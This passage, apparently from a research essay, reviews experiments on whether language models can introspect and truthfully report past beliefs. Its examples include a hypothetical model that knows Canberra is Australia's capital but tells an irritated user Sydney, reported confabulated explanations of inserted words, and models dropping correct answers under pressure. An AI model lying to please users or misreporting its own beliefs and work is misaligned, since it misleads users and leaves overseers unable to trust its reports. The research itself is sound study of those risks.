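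Other attempts have had mixed results. An informal study, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training. Lederman and Mahowald's success with the same Llama model counts against this, though their results depended heavily on the prompt. *Introspection or entropy?*, another informal study, accepts that open models' reports can depend on the planted state but argues that these reports fail Lindsey's stricter criteria. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected planted concepts across varied prompts with no false alarms, and performed best when speaking as their usual assistant. Models therefore seem able to report an unusual internal state sometimes, but this depends heavily on the model and the question.

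Most of these experiments test reports about what is happening in the model now. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to testing retrospective reports, because it tests whether the model detects a thought planted in its previous message. With better prompting, an open model with 32 billion parameters detected about 39% of the planted thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly distinguish a model that recognises the thought from one that is merely more likely to mention it.

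### Words the model did not choose

In his most relevant experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before it could answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its response. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could tell that it hadn't meant to say an inserted word, such as "bread", by rereading the conversation and judging that the word was a strange reply, as any reader could. To test whether Opus 4.1 was also using its earlier internal state, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in its activations for the sentence before the inserted word. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but Opus 4.1 now often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

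He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting a concept unrelated to the word didn't have the same effect, and neither did planting bread in the later question instead of before the reply. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case planting the concept had only garbled its reading. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

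This is good evidence that a report about an earlier reply can depend on the model's state before that reply. The model also got its past wrong, since it never chose the word "bread". Lindsey suggests that the network compares what it had been about to say with what appears in its turn. In ordinary use this comparison would usually give the right result, but here it gave the wrong one because he had changed one side of it.

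The comparison is about what the model was going to say, not what it believed. Suppose a model knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra but decides to tell an irritated user that it is Sydney. "Sydney" would match what the model was about to say just as well as it would for an honest model that had made a mistake. The model could truthfully report that it meant to say "Sydney", and we still wouldn't know whether it believed that Sydney was the capital. The same problem arises with the Great Wall myth. The model wrote the first answer itself, so the comparison should find a match whether the model believed the myth or was only repeating it.

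### How well models recognise their own answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models do respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next:

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. A version of Llama without post-training didn't show this difference, and neither did the smallest models they tested.

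One experiment varied the character that a Llama model was playing. The model's entropy was lower when it read its own text in the character that had written it than when it read the text in a different character. So a model that has dropped the role of Darwin may have weaker evidence that it wrote Darwin's lines than that it wrote its ordinary answers.

The model's reports don't automatically draw on these signs. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models could say when someone had inserted part of their reply, but did so through a different mechanism, which became active only just before they had to answer the question. So the model seems to work out which words are its own when asked, rather than keeping a running record.

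*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaces a single word in a model's own output, lets the model continue, and tests whether it mentions the odd word without being asked directly. All 19 models had given the new word a low probability, and their predictions became less certain after it. But they remarked on the word in only 1% to 46% of their replies, depending on the model, and almost never said that someone had changed it. Some blamed a typo or described the word as a playful choice of their own.

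Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, chose harmless questions that the model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers games from small studios or big ones. They then inserted opinions that made it appear to have argued for the other side. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how they were made, and never disowned text it had written.

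With those figures, a denial tells us much more than an admission. Suppose that half of the answers we ask about are insertions, and that the model identifies 35% of them and wrongly disowns none of its own. If it says "I didn't write that", we can be sure that it didn't. If it says "I wrote that", the chance that someone else did is still

0.65 / (0.65 + 1) = 39%.

But the same model or a similar one may behave very differently on another task. When Wang and colleagues asked about longer programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of the successful work it had done itself. A denial from a model that does this would be almost no evidence about whether it had done the work.

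Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion. When the insertion was a complete earlier message, the model both returned to its usual preference and claimed the message as its own 28% of the time. Its preference had not changed, although a user might think it had. Its mistake was about who wrote the message.

People make similar mistakes. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask people to choose between two things and then secretly hand them the one they rejected. When the choice was between photographs of faces, at most 26% of people noticed, according to *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). The rest explained a choice they had never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version in which 50 people compared answers from AI systems. Even those who could describe the trick afterwards had missed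 most of the swaps. Some people who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Like Opus 4.5 with its preferences, they had kept some trace of their original view but could not report it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when they see it as their own. This tendency almost disappeared when researchers told a model that the answer came from a different model of similar size. A model may therefore defend an inserted answer because it appears under the assistant's name, and may later say "Yes, I believed that" for the same reason.

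### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model can report its own states, it should know things about itself that an outsider with the same information doesn't. Philosophers call this privileged access. Researchers can test for it by having a model predict its own behaviour and checking whether other models predict that behaviour equally well.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models on records of the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of privileged access. Without this training, most models' predictions fitted their own behaviour no better than that of other models. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did somewhat better, but only GPT-4o beat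 the strategy of always predicting the most common answer, and only narrowly.

Lindsey describes a challenge to this result by Song and colleagues, who found that a model is better at predicting other models the more similar they are to it. A model is most similar to itself, and they found that it predicts itself no better than this similarity would lead us to expect. Your identical twin might also predict your reaction to a joke unusually well, without any access to your mind. Lindsey thinks models do have an advantage in predicting themselves, but that it needn't involve any awareness of their internal states.

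In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar ran a much broader test, reported in *Strangers to Themselves*. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, through nine evaluations of behaviour on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. One evaluation, which resembles the pressured answer, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer on various exam subjects when the user objects. For each model, Blandfort and Pawar compared these rates with predictions of them. The table shows the average correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

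| Information given | Who predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Another model acting as an analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
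| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | A simple average | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The larger, more recent models were not clearly better at describing themselves. For behaviours that are harmful at high rates, models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject.

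A defender of privileged access could object that the averages include topics on which all models behave much the same, leaving little to know about any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of measurable variation particular to each model was as low as 4% on exam ability but as high as 97% on some tests of whether models follow policies while using tools. On two such tests, models given the exact questions predicted better when answering about themselves than about AI in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted the same behaviour about equally well (0.24 and 0.21). The models saw only the start of these long tasks, so the low figures may partly reflect how hard it is to predict what happens later.

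These are predictions about behaviour rather than reports of past beliefs, but the two are closely connected, especially for an interpretivist. A model that can't predict when it will give way has to rely on some other source to know whether it gave way or changed its mind. One likely source is its general picture of how assistants behave.

### Reports that follow a description

A model may also change its report because of how someone describes what has happened to it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four leading models of late 2025 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step, the model had to rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. Szeider examines only whether the ratings are stable, and doesn't assume that the models felt anything.

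In some runs, the model could also use a tool described as resetting its "internal processing state" and relieving strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after it used the reset tool but didn't change after it used a neutral tool for checking the system's status. The relief-themed description produced the whole effect even when the message afterwards was plainer. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and report only their progress. None of the 200 runs succeeded at the task.

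Szeider allows that the description might instead have changed some internal state and that the models might have reported the change correctly, much as a patient can feel better after taking a sugar pill. His test can't rule this out, because each rating concerns the model's present state.

A similar test for retrospective reports wouldn't have this problem, because what a model believed ten messages ago can't change. After the model has answered the question about the Wall, an investigator could make two copies of the conversation. In one, the model would get a tool described as clearing up misconceptions, and in the other, a tool described as checking the date. Neither tool would do anything. If the model is more likely to say it had believed the myth in the first copy, the tool's description is influencing its report. A different earlier state can't explain the result, because both copies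 have the same history up to that point.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't reliably report their states on their own, developers may be able to train them to do so. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to name concepts that researchers had briefly planted in its activations. It did only 7.5 percentage points worse on new concepts than on those it had trained on, so it hadn't just memorised the patterns. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that the model represents the fact that it is in such a state.

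Lindsey also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that is closer to ordinary decisions. They trained GPT-4o to make choices by giving different attributes randomly chosen weights. The model could then state these weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training improved its reports. This is encouraging after Freedman and Toni's finding that models' explanations often don't match their choices. But Plunkett and colleagues set the weights themselves, so they knew what a correct report would be.

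Training can also change the behaviour that the model is supposed to report. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models sometimes predicted that behaviour better, but they also began to behave differently, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour, which weakens Perez and Long's hope that training on checkable questions would make models reliable on questions that nobody can check.

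To train a model to report its past beliefs, developers could use as the correct answers what it said in response to neutral questions before any pressure began. If the model's earlier belief usually matches its present one, it can score well by judging the claim again and reporting the result as its past belief. The training should therefore include many conversations in which good evidence has changed the model's mind. It should also include some in which someone else wrote the earlier answer in the model's turn, or the model could learn to say that it believed whatever appears there.

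### From words and choices to beliefs

Checking a model's self-report requires different evidence depending on whether the report is about a word, a choice, an experience or a belief. For a word, the network has an earlier prediction of what it was about to say, and Lindsey's experiment suggests that some models use this prediction when they report. For a choice, researchers can compare the model's account with a long series of its decisions. For an experience, they have no agreed way to identify the state independently of the report. Belief is more promising than experience because researchers can estimate what a model believes from its neutral answers, decisions and activations, then test whether its later report depends on that belief.

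Researchers could adapt the bread experiment to test whether a later self-report tracks the earlier state. Before the model answers a question, they would alter the internal state that represents a claim as true or false, while keeping the words of the answer fixed. They would then remove the alteration before asking whether the model had believed its answer, because otherwise the report might reflect only what the model believes when asked. As controls, they could alter the model's view of an unrelated claim, or make the change after the answer. Neither should affect the report. Lindsey lists using whole propositions instead of single concepts as an open question for this kind of work.

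Researchers would also need to find the right state without relying on self-reports. Šekrst criticises experiments that identify a supposed state of consciousness by comparing activations when models claim to be conscious with those when they deny it. The difference may only be a tendency to make the claim, which would explain why strengthening it produces more claims. She thinks that work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), which swaps one concept for another, avoids this problem. A direction found by comparing "I believed that" with "I never believed that" would have the same defect, but researchers could avoid it by using true and false statements about geography instead.

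The experiments so far give no comparable support to a model's reports about its past beliefs. When a model under pressure says "I never believed it was Canberra", its answer may depend on the user's mood, on phrases from training or on a fresh judgement about the question. We would need evidence against all of these before giving that answer more weight than the model's first one. We are better placed when a report has consequences that someone can check. If a model says that it took Okafor and Mensah for two different people, an investigator can go back to the point before the model learned the truth and ask it how many employees the files describe. If it answers two, she has good evidence for what it believed, and the report helped her choose the question.
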